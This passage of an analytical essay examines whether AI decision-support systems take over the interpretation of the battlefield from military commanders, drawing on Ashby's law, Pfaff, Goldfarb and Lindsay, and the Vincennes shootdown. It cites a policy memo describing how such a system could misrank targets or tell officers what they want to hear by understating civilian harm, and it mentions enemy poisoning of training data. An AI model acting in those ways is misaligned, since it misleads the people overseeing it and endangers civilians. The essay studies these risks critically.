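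The essay predicts five kinds of damage. Commanders' authority would shrink to approving or rejecting what the machine produces. Different systems would frame the same events differently, so the parts of a force would no longer share an understanding of the battle. Officers would lose the ability to reinterpret a battle, and would lose the initiative as a result. Priorities would drift from the commander's intent towards whatever patterns the model detects. Accountability would be lost because nobody could reconstruct why the machine framed events as it did.

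The essay asserts these claims without data, incidents or tests, and it says that every senior leader already feels the warning signs without naming one who does. Its third condition also comes close to assuming the conclusion. The prediction about conflicting systems counts against the other claims, because if one model rates a contact as high-risk and another detects nothing, the officers at least know that something is in doubt. The essay proposes having more software compare the models before people see the results, but this would add another machine interpretation and could hide the disagreement.

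A companion note, genxtechwriter's *Interpretation as Command Risk*, calls interpretation "an unacknowledged command function". "Unacknowledged" is too strong, at least for the U.S. Army, which lists understanding first among the things commanders must do themselves.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways (2026), makes the case more carefully. It argues that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it", and gives an example in which analysts ask a system to find and rank targets. The system combines intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and civilians' social media posts about military movements, then returns a ranked list with confidence levels, sources and estimates of civilian harm. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst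 asks for options that use only what is already in position. The system returns one with a larger blast radius, along with a new estimate of civilian harm. An officer, the authorising commander and a military lawyer then weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes.

In this example, people set the task, pick the target, change the constraints and make the final judgment. But both the estimate of harm they weigh at the end and their belief that there is a target at all came from the system. The procedure doesn't require any of them to look at the vehicles.

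That matters mainly because the system's outputs could be wrong. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list ways this could happen without anyone noticing. A system with a slightly mistaken training objective might rank easily confirmed, low-value targets above important ones. One that learned to stay consistent with doctrine might misinterpret an enemy who fights irregularly. A system might also give officers the answers they want, and understate civilian harm when an accurate figure would hinder the mission. Researchers have observed failures of these kinds in experiments with advanced models, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways claim only that they could plausibly affect military systems.

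Rosen and Anderson-Samways also expect the problem to grow. As a system does more of the synthesis, its operators may leave more of the reasoning to it, and then lose the skill to do that reasoning themselves. A March 2026 white paper in NATO's lessons-learned portal raises a related worry, which it calls "automation momentum". The phrase suggests that once software has started a process, the process carries people along, and stopping to doubt it takes more effort than going on. The paper's presence in the portal does not make it NATO policy.

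In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a review from the University of Southern Denmark, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) question the word "support" because it implies that the software helps people decide, when it often appears to diminish their role. They define human agency as the capacity to understand the context, decide deliberately and act in a way that keeps someone responsible. A system that offers only one or a few options makes other courses harder to choose, and the people involved may end up simply approving what it proposes.

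The most vivid evidence for this view comes from a senior American targeting expert, who told Bloomberg that he could sign off 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. The faster rate cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. He described the work as "Accept. Accept. Accept." His account doesn't show how many of the 80 he should have refused, or whether he refused more when he worked more slowly.

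Nadibaidze and colleagues also cite an estimate that intelligence staff perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. If so, a machine that takes over intelligence work takes over most of targeting, not just a preliminary step. However, they do not claim that the machine takes command. In their account, people and machines share agency in ways that are hard to separate, and they object to treating the software as an actor in its own right. This seems closer to the truth than the essay's picture of a machine performing the first act of command, because the people who chose the categories, thresholds and training data also helped shape what the officer sees.

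### Ashby's law

A theorem from cybernetics, the study of control and communication, can make the worry about lost choices more exact. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, W. Ross Ashby (1956) used "variety" to mean the number of states that someone can tell apart. He usually counted it in bits, so two possibilities make one bit and each doubling adds another.

Ashby imagined a game. A disturbance D makes a move, a regulator R sees it and replies, and the two moves together determine an outcome O. Suppose that any single reply, if R kept repeating it, would give a different outcome for every disturbance. Then the number of different outcomes cannot fall below the number of disturbances divided by the number of replies. In bits, the division becomes a subtraction:

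V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

Under the law of requisite variety, a regulator can produce the same good outcome every time only if it has enough different responses to match the different things that can happen.

Suppose an enemy may attack down one of four roads, numbered from west to east, and a commander has one reserve to send. The outcome is how many roads west or east of the attack the reserve ends up, so always sending it to the same road would produce a different outcome for each attack. The commander sees the enemy only through a display, which may show the exact road, only "west" or "east", or only that an attack has begun.

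| Attack comes down | Display shows the road | Display shows "west" or "east" | Display shows "attack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road 1 | Reserve to 1, misses by 0 | Reserve to 1, misses by 0 | Reserve to 1, misses by 0 |
| Road 2 | Reserve to 2, misses by 0 | Reserve to 1, misses by 1 to the west | Reserve to 1, misses by 1 to the west |
| Road 3 | Reserve to 3, misses by 0 | Reserve to 3, misses by 0 | Reserve to 1, misses by 2 to the west |
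| Road 4 | Reserve to 4, misses by 0 | Reserve to 3, misses by 1 to the west | Reserve to 1, misses by 3 to the west |
| Different outcomes | 1 (0 bits) | 2 (1 bit) | 4 (2 bits) |

The enemy has two bits of variety in every column. The commander's replies have two bits in the first column, one in the second and none in the third, so the outcomes have zero, one and two bits, which is exactly the difference. The commander has the same reserve, the same four roads and the same authority in all three cases, so a coarser display removes only the ability to match the order to what the enemy does.

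Guessing doesn't help. A commander who sees "west" could toss a coin between roads 1 and 2, and would then be using all four roads over a series of attacks. But Ashby proved a second form of the law that covers this case, where H stands for uncertainty in bits and H(R|D) for the uncertainty that remains about the reply once the disturbance is known:

H(O) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

Coin-tossing raises H(R) from one bit to two, but it also raises H(R|D) from zero to one, so the minimum stays at one bit. The actual result is slightly worse than before, because the reserve can now miss on either side. Only replies that track the enemy reduce the uncertainty, and a commander who relies only on a display cannot track differences that the display has merged. This is probably the strongest form of the critics' argument, because it holds however able or independent-minded the commander is.

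It has an important exception, though. Suppose a crossroads lets the reserve reach roads 1 and 2 equally fast. Then showing both as "west" costs nothing. Ashby allowed for such cases, and Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* writes the allowance as a buffering term K:

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Principia Cybernetica Web adds that a popular stronger version, in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as its surroundings, is false in general. A bacterium has only two actions, speeding up or slowing down its random movements, yet it usually finds food and avoids poison.

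People often stretch Ashby's law beyond what he proved. *Requisite Variety and the Difference that Makes a Difference*, an introduction to a reprint of one of his papers, criticizes many later references for distorting his idea or having little connection with it. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, goes further and calls the law "a limited tautology" that can mislead designers who treat it as an empirical truth. Ashby himself wrote that the law does not depend on experiment, since it concerns possible arrangements of a table. The law therefore proves that hiding a difference that matters does harm, but it can't be used to determine which differences a particular battlefield display hides or whether they matter.

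### The pinhole

The white paper on automation momentum tries to measure how much data a display leaves out. Its example is a system that presents 100 targets, at 4 megabytes each, out of 6 terabytes of data a day. The targets add up to 400 megabytes, so the commander sees about 0.0067% of the data, or one part in 15,000. The paper compares this to looking through a pinhole.

Six terabytes is a realistic amount. Ukraine's OCHI system, which collects drone footage, was storing five or six terabytes of new data a day, according to a report carried by ThePrint in December 2024. Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, reports that Ukraine is adding more than five terabytes of footage a day to a portal for its allies. But both figures measure archives of the fighting. OCHI began as a way to show commanders the video from all nearby drone crews side by side, and its developers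 only later thought of keeping the footage. No single commander had to interpret the whole archive, and the crews had presumably watched much of it as they flew.

A more serious problem is that the calculation counts bytes, which are a poor measure of variety. If engineers compressed the same video to half its size, the share of data reaching the commander would double to 0.013%, but the commander would still see the same 100 targets. If the system sent a line of text for each target instead of a 4-megabyte image, the share would fall thousands of times over, although the commander might decide just as well.

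Most video is also redundant. Ashby gives the example of British traffic lights, whose three lamps could form eight combinations but show only four, so they carry two bits instead of a possible three. Drone footage is far more redundant. A camera that hovers over a wood for a minute at 25 frames a second records 1,500 nearly identical pictures of trees. If a truck drives in halfway through, one picture of the truck and the time it appeared give most of the information in the footage.

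Variety also depends on the observer. A signaller with two semaphore arms, each with eight positions, can make 64 arrangements, but Ashby points out that someone too far away to tell the arms apart can distinguish only 36. Likewise, an officer who cannot recognise a rocket launcher in a thermal image may learn more from the word "launcher" than from an hour of the original film, in which case the filter has increased the variety that officer can use.

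The percentage is equally poor evidence that a filter is safe. Suppose the system has missed a single launcher whose discovery would have changed the battle. Adding its 4-megabyte image would leave the share of data that gets through at 0.0067%, to two significant figures. A useful measure would count the important things that the filter drops. Janes reports a figure of this sort from Ukraine's defence ministry, which says its automated detector finds 70% of all targets in real time. The 30% it does not find in real time is a much better reason to worry than the 99.99% of data filtered out.

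Even the share of targets missed is an incomplete measure, because it covers only things that somebody has defined as targets. RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* predicts that AI support will favour quantifiable measures over qualitative ones. A system with that bias would easily include a confidence score but might leave out a drone pilot's hunch, and no one would count that omission as a miss.

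### Who chose the filter

Ashby's own work contains a reply to the critics. He argued that when something changes too often for a person to control by hand, the person can choose a machine to control it. In one of his examples, someone wants to correct the temperature of a water bath 100 times a day for a year. That takes 36,500 decisions to heat or cool, each worth one bit. If building a thermostat takes only 1,000 bits of selection, the owner gets about 36 bits of regulation for each bit of selection. The thermostat makes every later decision, yet it would be odd to say that it has taken control of the bath from its owner.

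A filter a commander has chosen can work the same way. The commander's critical information requirements (CCIR) are already such a filter, and software that applied them to every drone feed would extend the commander's control well beyond what any staff could manage.

The comparison is limited because the owner of the bath knows exactly what temperature he wants, while commanders cannot list in advance everything that will matter. Ashby's saving also depends on the disturbances being repetitive. Water cools in much the same way every day, but an enemy who learns what the detector looks for will start hiding things differently, so a filter that once helped the commander may fail within months.

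Many commanders also have less choice than the owner of the bath. Ashby also describes a person who protects an apparatus from voltage fluctuations by picking a stabiliser from a catalogue of three. This gives him far more control than he could exert by hand, though Ashby admits that his dependence on the manufacturer is blatant. An officer who picks one of three detection settings is in much the same position. The choice helps only if the settings' designers wanted roughly what the officer wants.

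Even when they did not, neither they nor their machine has necessarily taken command. A river limits where an army can cross without commanding the army. If a detector misses half-hidden launchers because its training images contained few of them, the commander loses some control over the battle, but nobody else gains it. Someone else does gain control if the filter serves their purposes. A higher headquarters might set the ranking to suit its own priorities, or an enemy might corrupt the training data, which is one of the dangers Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe.

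The critics are right about some headquarters and wrong about others, depending on who sets the filter and whether anyone can challenge it. Two headquarters could use the same software and receive the same 100 targets from the same 6 terabytes of data. In the first, the staff set the ranking to fit the commander's priorities, can see which areas no sensor has covered, and lower the threshold when they suspect hidden launchers. An officer who doubts a label can open the original video and has time to watch it. In the second, the settings came with the software, nobody at the headquarters can change them, and an officer has 45 seconds for each target. The software passes on the same small fraction of the data in both, but only the second commander is reduced to approving or rejecting the targets it selects.

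## The view that machines should prepare the picture and humans should judge it

Supporters of AI decision support agree with critics that software now does a lot of the sorting and labelling, but they think this leaves officers more time for judgment, which people do best. *The Battle Is Won in the Decision, Not in the Data* (Shackelford and Lilly, 2026), by two serving US Army officers, argues that AI can speed up decisions as long as leaders remain the "fulcrum" of command. The Jerusalem Post presents a version of this view in which AI filters reports, classifies targets and generates courses of action, while the commander remains "the sole decision-maker". Critics would reply that the software has by then made most of the choices. Supporters therefore need to explain why the choices left to the commander are the ones that matter.

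### The virtual hilltop

In 2021 Lieutenant General Michael Groen, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Breaking Defense that AI could help commanders towards what Clausewitz called *coup d'oeil*, the ability to grasp a battle at a glance. Napoleon could stand on a hill, see troops falling back and send a rider with orders. By the time of Gettysburg, some battlefields had grown too big for that, and armies came to rely on telegraphs, radios and large staffs. Groen described tents full of people on phones and email, whose answers might be hours or days old when they reached the commander. The generators and antennas also made the headquarters easy to find and hit.

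The remedy was a "virtual hilltop", an AI-driven display that would show one commander the whole battlefield. Groen cautioned that AI would not turn everybody into a Napoleon.

The comparison is slightly too generous to the display. From a real hill, Napoleon saw men moving backwards and had to work out for himself whether they were fleeing or regrouping. A display that marks them "retreating" restores a commander's broad view of the field, but it also interprets some of what the commander sees.

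### Cheaper prediction, more valuable judgment

One reason not to mind machines preparing the picture comes from economics. When bread gets cheaper, people want more butter, because they use the two together. Goldfarb and Lindsay apply this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), arguing that as machine learning makes prediction easier, the human judgment used with it becomes more valuable. They developed the argument in a longer article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022).

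Prediction here means filling in missing information from the information available, which includes recognising a vehicle in a photograph as well as forecasting where it will go. Judgment means deciding how good or bad each possible outcome would be.

An invented case shows how the two fit together. Suppose software puts the chance that some vehicles are guarding an air defence battery at 40%. Call that chance p, the benefit of hitting a real battery b, and the cost of firing at nothing c. A strike is worthwhile if

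p × b > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c / (b + c)

Let b be 10 for two commanders. The first has plenty of missiles, so c is 2 and she should strike at any chance above 17%. The second has one salvo left and needs it for a bridge tomorrow, so c is 15 and he should wait for a chance above 60%. If both see the same 40% on their screens, she fires and he doesn't, and the software could not work out from the drone footage which decision is right.

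The example also shows a limit to the argument, since better prediction can make judgment matter less in any one case. If better software moved the estimate to 5% or 95%, the two commanders would make the same decision despite their different judgments. Demand for judgment still grows because there are many more cases, and because war keeps producing ones in which the prediction stays uncertain. Goldfarb and Lindsay classify military work on this basis.

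| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a system picks the wrong target |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

They also expect the enemy's actions to shift tasks in this table between machines and humans. Once software becomes good at solving a problem, a sensible opponent changes the problem, and somebody has to notice that the old data no longer apply.

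The problem with this scheme is that it assigns interpretation to the machine. Goldfarb and Lindsay equate prediction with the "orient" stage of Boyd's loop and describe AI as taking over "the interpretation of information". Georgia Tech's summary of their work also describes prediction as interpreting data. Their defence of human judgment therefore gives the machine most of what the critics want humans to keep. In the example, p is the chance of an air defence battery. The formula leaves out the possibility of a column that has run out of fuel unless somebody thought to include it, so a commander who only sets the payoffs is choosing within a list that someone else made.

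Goldfarb and Lindsay partly answer this point, because they also want people to decide which data to collect and which predictions to make. They even want junior soldiers near the fighting to assess whether the data behind a prediction are reliable, and to reprogram systems when something unforeseen happens, though they recognise that this work is demanding for soldiers of that rank.

### The oddly spaced vehicles

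Pfaff gives people a larger part in interpretation. He is a retired Army colonel with a doctorate in philosophy who watched four years of the XVIII Airborne Corps's experiments with AI targeting. The corps's small targeting cell is the source of the claim that 20 people can do the work of 2,000. Pfaff takes the cell as evidence that AI redistributes thinking as well as speeding it up. He draws on Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation aboard ships and concluded that the crew, charts and instruments work out the ship's position together. On this view, a headquarters also thinks as a group of people and tools, so the useful question is how to divide the work between them.

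His opening example, of armoured vehicles whose spacing suits neither a defence nor an attack, shows how he would divide the work between machines and humans. The steps in the table below are his, and the last two columns identify the interpretation in each step and who does it.

| What happens | Interpretive act | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor network detects armoured vehicles spread out in a contested valley | Deciding what the objects are and that they belong together | Machine |
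| At first glance the formation looks routine | Matching it to a familiar type | Probably a soldier, though Pfaff does not specify |
| A model flags the spacing as anomalous | Deciding what is normal, and that this is not | Machine |
| The operations centre suggests a feint, or a screen for air defences, long-range weapons or a command post | Proposing explanations | Soldiers |
| They adjust the model to look for electronic signals, supply vehicles and patterns of communication | Deciding what would count as evidence | Soldiers, with the machine searching |
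| Without a prompt, the model checks earlier reports for a precedent | Deciding which past cases are similar | Machine |
| As more data arrive, the model refines its analysis of what the enemy intends | Judging the enemy's purpose | Machine, using data that soldiers keep collecting |

Pfaff thinks that without AI, people would have reviewed the sensor data by hand, and separate staff sections would have investigated the signals, the supply trucks and the radio traffic. By the time they had briefed one another, the enemy might have finished setting up whatever the vehicles were protecting. He calls this older process an intentional straw man, since real headquarters have already improved on it. Still, it is plausible that, as he claims, AI lets the staff spend less time assembling the picture and more time testing what it means and deciding how much risk to take.

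In the scene that Matei and Reed describe, Captain Shevchenko did no such testing and requested his strike while analysts at headquarters were still working through the wider battlefield. Part of the difference is that his software gave him a likely explanation, whereas the soldiers in Pfaff's operations centre received an unexplained oddity and had to think of an explanation themselves. This is probably the most attractive feature of Pfaff's example, and it depends on a design choice. If the same model had labelled the vehicles "probable air defence screen", the discussion might never have started.

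### Puzzles, mysteries and explanations

Pfaff bases his division of labour on the distinction that the economists John Kay and Mervyn King draw between puzzles and mysteries. A puzzle, such as identifying a vehicle or matching a signal to a known transmitter, has a right answer, and more data and computing power usually help find it. A mystery concerns things like intent, deception and shifting priorities. More data may not solve it, and people may be unable to tell when they have found the answer. Pfaff gives the puzzles largely to machines and leaves commanders responsible for the mysteries.

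Identifying objects and judging intentions also need different kinds of checking. A soldier can check a model's claim that something is a tank by looking at the image, but no image shows what an enemy general intends. A model's accuracy in identifying tanks is therefore little evidence of its accuracy in judging the general's intentions.

Mysteries call for a kind of reasoning that philosophers call abduction. Pfaff separates it from two more familiar kinds:

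- **Deduction** applies a rule. If only supply trucks have three axles and travel in convoys, then three-axle trucks in a convoy are supply trucks. The conclusion is certain if the rule is true.
- **Induction** extends a pattern. Enemy vehicles have attacked every time anyone saw them in a V formation, so the vehicles now in a V formation are probably attacking.
- **Abduction** starts from a surprise and proposes an explanation to test. These vehicles are unusually far apart, and spreading out makes vehicles harder to detect, so perhaps they are trying to avoid detection.

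These mistakes are easy to make. When Pfaff sets out the deduction formally, he writes that *all* supply trucks have three axles, which would not rule out a three-axle command vehicle. His example of abduction also illustrates that an abductive conclusion is only the best of the explanations somebody has thought of. It adds hiding as a third explanation for widely spaced vehicles, while the soldiers in his opening story consider only a feint and a screen.

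Software can help here by noticing more surprises, finding precedents and gathering evidence for several explanations at once. Some writers deny that it can go further. Hunter and Bowen (2024), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argue that command needs abduction while machine learning is inductive, and that no amount of data or computing power will close the gap. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, make the same argument about generative AI, citing a July 2025 exercise at the US Army War College. Army strategists in training used Donovan, an AI planning assistant, to help draft American policy after an imaginary Chinese cyberattack. Neither the scenario, the students' papers nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, but the lead facilitator noticed the omission.

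This is thin evidence for such a large claim. Wilcox and Metcalf call it anecdotal, and the students missed Taiwan too. In another of their exercises that month, Donovan ran on GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since overtaken. Its training text surely contained plenty about Taiwan, so it probably failed to identify Taiwan as relevant rather than lacking the data. More generally, a model's having learned from past patterns does not settle what it can produce. It may well suggest a feint, a screen and an attempt to hide, and testing is needed to find out whether its suggestions are any good.

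An essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, argues that as AI becomes more inventive in strategy, commanders will find it harder to understand why its advice is good. Pfaff discusses a human precedent, Ulysses Grant's Vicksburg campaign. Grant went against the accepted principles of war by leaving his supply lines behind and crossing the Mississippi with his line of retreat unprotected. His subordinate William Sherman did not see the possibilities that Grant saw. If software had proposed the plan, a careful staff would probably have tested it against doctrine and rejected it.

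### Authority that moves

Annett (2026), a research fellow at the US National Defense University, takes the view further in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*. She expects orientation to become "increasingly machine-mediated" because events on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace together move too fast for unaided people. She wants human authority to move among three positions as tempo, uncertainty and the risk of escalation change, rather than stay at one fixed point of approval.

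A human *in the loop* approves an action before it happens, which helps with legal clarity and escalation. A human *on the loop* lets the machine start actions but watches and can intervene. A human *near the loop* continuously influences framing, thresholds and intent.

In the valley, a commander near the loop might set how unusual a formation must be before the model flags it. An officer on the loop could watch as the software sent drones towards unusual formations by itself. An officer in the loop would have to approve any strike that risked widening the war.

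The near-the-loop position is the most direct answer to the critics, since it gives commanders a say in how the picture is framed before they see it. It is also the least settled part of the proposal. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (May 2026), Annett and her colleague James Giordano define "near the loop" as AI working within its own niche while people step in or watch as circumstances require, and the definition no longer mentions framing.

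Annett and Giordano agree with the critics on several points. In *Losing the Loop* (2026), they accept that software which only advises can shape perception before deliberation starts, and they want officers to question its assumptions. In the May article, they call human approval of each strike an obvious but wrong answer, because the algorithms may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets by the time a human reviews the strike. They propose building the commander's intent into the software beforehand.

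They express this as a weighting, W(f), applied to the software's behaviour, A(f), to give its governed behaviour, S(f), where f is frequency. Slow-changing things such as the commander's intent have low frequencies and pass through. Quick reactions have high frequencies, and the weighting strengthens or dampens them according to context. The idea is appealing, but they do not explain how to measure the frequency of an intention. They also define S(f) as the resulting behaviour in the text and as "supervisory constraints" in a caption, so it is best to treat the formula as an analogy.

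Goldfarb and Lindsay expect decisions to concentrate at the top when people can specify their judgment in advance, because one choice then governs many cases. That would work against mission command. Software that applies the commander's intent on behalf of subordinates might do so more faithfully than they would in the cases the commander foresaw, but worse in the others.

*Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, August 2026) gave a better reason for letting machines orient. People typically observe a situation early and then spend time deciding, so their understanding may be out of date when they act. Machines could keep observing and reinterpreting the situation throughout, within limits that people set, and a person would return to make the decision. An officer considering a strike on the spread-out vehicles would then know if they had moved in the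 meantime.

*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) disputes the premise, arguing that AI cannot reliably complement people in understanding the strategic environment, let alone replace them. Even if it can, movable authority has two problems. First, tempo and escalation risk often rise together, as when missiles seem to be coming. High tempo calls for a human who watches, while high escalation risk calls for a human who approves, and Annett gives no rule for choosing between them. Second, the officer would often learn how risky the situation was from the machine's picture, so a machine that mistook a nuclear launcher for a conventional one could keep people out of the loop when they ought to be in it.

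### Who decides what is odd

In Pfaff's own example, the machine determines what counts as an anomaly, which is already interpretation. It can measure the distance between two vehicles, but to classify that distance as too wide for a defence, it must compare it with how the enemy normally defends. If fear of drones has led the enemy to spread out everywhere, wide spacing is now normal and the model's norm is out of date.

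The distinction between puzzles and mysteries does not keep the machine out of judgment either. Measuring the gap is a puzzle, but whether the gap is strange depends on the enemy's intent, which is a mystery. By the end of the example, the model is also analysing that intent.

If the model does not flag a dangerous formation, nobody asks the soldiers to explain it, as with the launchers that a detector misses. An enemy who learned what the model looked for could space the important vehicles as doctrine prescribes and scatter some trucks elsewhere as decoys. In fairness to Pfaff, the vehicles in his story did not look unusual at first glance, so a headquarters that relied on that glance would have missed them.

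Pfaff largely concedes the point. He writes that AI moves "reasoning, interpretation, and judgment" from people to processes they can only partly see or control, and that these systems shape the conditions under which commanders form beliefs. He replies that people should judge the whole arrangement by how well it fits its environment, and that the fit only has to be better than the enemy's. A mosquito understands very little, but it senses what it needs to survive. Similarly, a headquarters needs a picture that brings out what matters, explanations good enough to act on, and feedback that corrects both. Pfaff proposes measures for each of these.

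If soldiers working with a model find more hidden batteries than soldiers alone, without making serious mistakes more often, it seems odd to object in principle to the model looking first. Commanders already rely on many instruments whose workings they could not explain.

Feedback helps much less when the decision is being made. Pfaff accepts that nobody can fully assess a decision until after its execution, and that even a successful plan may rest on a spurious correlation. Feedback also provides little information about formations that nobody flagged. One of his measures counts the anomalies a model misses, but to calculate it somebody has to examine a sample of the unflagged formations and decide independently which were anomalous.

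Dividing the work according to what machines and humans each do well may also weaken the humans' ability to judge. Pfaff describes a paradox in which people become worse at checking a system as it becomes more reliable, because they pay less attention and lose practice. He compares this to a story about Natufian hunters who killed only male gazelles, to preserve the herd, and always chose the largest. Over time the gazelles grew smaller, until the herd was hardly worth hunting. Similarly, if officers learn to test pictures by assembling them, an army that leaves all the assembling to software could lose officers' ability to test what the software produces.

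Pfaff thinks armies should embrace the paradox and design systems that warn people about such effects. But fit with the environment alone is no reason to keep people judging, because a headquarters whose officers approved everything unread would also fit its environment very well as long as it kept winning. Pfaff separately recommends preserving human judgment, arguing that people are good at drawing explanations from ambiguous cues and that AI can augment this ability but not replicate it. His case for the human role therefore depends on this limit of AI, and better machines could weaken it.

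## The view that commanders have never interpreted first

Another view is that commanders gave up the first interpretation of the battlefield long ago, when armies outgrew what one person could see and generals came to rely on scouts, staff officers, maps and instruments for information about the enemy. If so, AI replaces the staff's first reading of the evidence, and the commander is about as far from that evidence as before. Critics of machine framing and supporters of decision support both assume instead that the first interpretation passes from the commander to the machine.

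In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) come closest to this view's central claim. They point out that human analysts traditionally turned raw intelligence into usable guidance, that computers later helped, and that AI now does more of the same work. Decision-support systems date from the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees. The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran* (2026) stresses the decades of investment behind the American use of AI. Neither article concludes that nothing has changed, and Wood and colleagues list framing effects among the software's dangers.

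### Aides, staffs and the directed telescope

The history comes largely from Martin van Creveld's *Command in War* (1985), which follows the problems of command from ancient Greece to Vietnam. *The Directed Telescope* (Griffin, 1985), a US Army study that builds on van Creveld's work, reports his view that command has always been mainly a search for certainty. The search never fully succeeds, so commanders keep sending people to look on their behalf.

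Griffin's examples begin with Alexander the Great, whose junior staff officers rode between the scattered columns of his army as couriers and observers. Firearms made it harder for commanders to see the whole battle, because armies spread out and smoke hid much of the field. At Blenheim in 1704 the Duke of Marlborough stood at the centre of his line and relied on aides who could judge the ground and the tactical situation for themselves.

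By the time of the Franco-Prussian War, a good staff did much more than carry messages. *The Case of the Prussian General Staff* describes the French staff as messengers and clerks, and says the French commander could not control his dispersed armies. Prussian officers had learned a common military theory, so Moltke could leave decisions to men on the spot. The other major powers soon copied him.

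Even so, "never" is too strong. Wellington said that the business of war was "guessing what was at the other side of the hill", and he could make that guess himself from what he saw on his own side of it.

Some of the most successful commanders also refused to rely on the staff's account alone. They sent a trusted officer, or a small group of officers, to look at whatever they wanted to know about and report to them outside the usual chain of command. Van Creveld calls this the "directed telescope". Napoleon found that his units' routine reports lacked detail, were sometimes biased, and often left out morale. He told one aide to report on a corps's infantry, guns, transport and hospitals, and on the rumours going round it.

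Field Marshal Montgomery did something similar in the Second World War with a handful of young officers, mostly majors. They went out to different parts of the front and came back with the true position of the forward patrols, the state of the ammunition and the local commander's plan for the next day. Many of them died doing this. Winston Churchill watched Montgomery question them closely for nearly two hours and thought their reports an invaluable check on what the headquarters had sent in.

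An aide serving as a general's "directed telescope" gave him a second account, from someone outside the staff whom he could cross-examine, but the aide had already interpreted what they saw. Griffin adds that some commanders took such reports at face value and failed in battle as a result. Commanders have therefore long depended on other people's interpretations, but several of the best thought this dangerous and worked hard to get round it.

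### Whose reading the machine replaces

A general could become a rubber stamp well before MSS existed. *Command in the Twenty-First Century*, the opening chapter of Anthony King's book on generalship, quotes General Stanley McChrystal, who led American special operations forces in Iraq from 2003 to 2008. Officers would wake him for life-or-death decisions. Unless he had followed the target the night before, he usually knew only what an officer had told him that morning, and he came to see his part as "a rubber stamp that slowed the process". The targeting expert who approved strikes with Maven described his own part similarly.

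McChrystal delegated decisions to people who knew more than he did, which works only if such people exist. If software labels the drone footage and analysts see only the labels, nobody further down the chain of command is better informed than the general.

King's work on AI supports the claim that machines are taking over the staff's job. *Digital Targeting* (King, 2024) examines how armed forces have already used AI rather than predicting how they will use it. It finds that they have used AI mainly to process data for intelligence and targeting, and much less to automate weapons. Its two cases are the British Army's mass COVID testing in Liverpool in 2020 and the XVIII Airborne Corps's help to Ukraine in finding Russian targets in 2022. According to its publisher, King's *AI, Automation, and War* (2025) argues that AI will not replace human commanders and will mainly improve military understanding.

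But King also describes command as increasingly collective, with the general less at the top of a hierarchy than in the middle of a network. This weakens the argument from continuity. If the whole headquarters shares in command, an analyst who decides that a shape under some trees is a launcher is exercising part of it. The commander rarely saw the evidence first under the old arrangement, but a person did, so replacing the analyst with a detector takes part of command away from people even though the general's work changes little.

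### Iran Air Flight 655

Having a person see the evidence first is not always a safeguard. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf with about 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, computers and displays. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered.

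The crew had reasons to expect an attack. They were in a high-speed gunfight with Iranian small boats, and intelligence had warned of something unusual over the Fourth of July weekend. Iran had also just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. When the airliner took off from there, the ship's radar detected it 47 nautical miles away. The airliner's first label came from regional guidance, which told ships to treat every track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". A headquarters had therefore decided how to label the aircraft before anyone on board had interpreted the radar contact.

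Next, the sailor responsible for identifying aircraft picked up a transponder signal that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. It appeared once or possibly twice, and may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground. His equipment did not follow the moving track automatically, and he had set it to the area around the airfield. He announced an F-14, and that label went into the ship's system. One officer suggested the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else disputed the identification.

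The ship sent repeated warnings and got no answer. When the aircraft was 12 to 15 miles away, the officer who coordinated tactical information began reporting that it was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. He repeated this whenever the internal circuit was free, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. The captain's chief adviser on air defence had the true altitude on his console but passed the report on without checking it. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

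Captain Will Rogers was concentrating on the boats. He worked from a large shared screen that could not show altitude in real time, and he usually left the smaller consoles to operators who were better trained on them. About 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, he decided to fire.

| | What the ship's systems recorded | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Type of aircraft | Nothing that settled it | An Iranian F-14 |
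| Transponder | A steady signal of a kind that airliners use; one or two stray military signals on a separate indicator | A military signal from this aircraft |
| Altitude | Climbing from take-off until the missiles hit at 13,500 feet | Descending fast |
| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide civilian corridor, three or four miles off its centre line | Turning out of the corridor to attack |

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) mention the case while discussing algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's correct advice. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. The investigation does not support the word "identified". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the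 type of aircraft", and he left that to human judgment. The airliner's transponder signal could not prove that it was civilian either, because an attacker might have sent the same kind of signal as camouflage. By the end, the system labeled the aircraft "F-14" because a person had entered that label.

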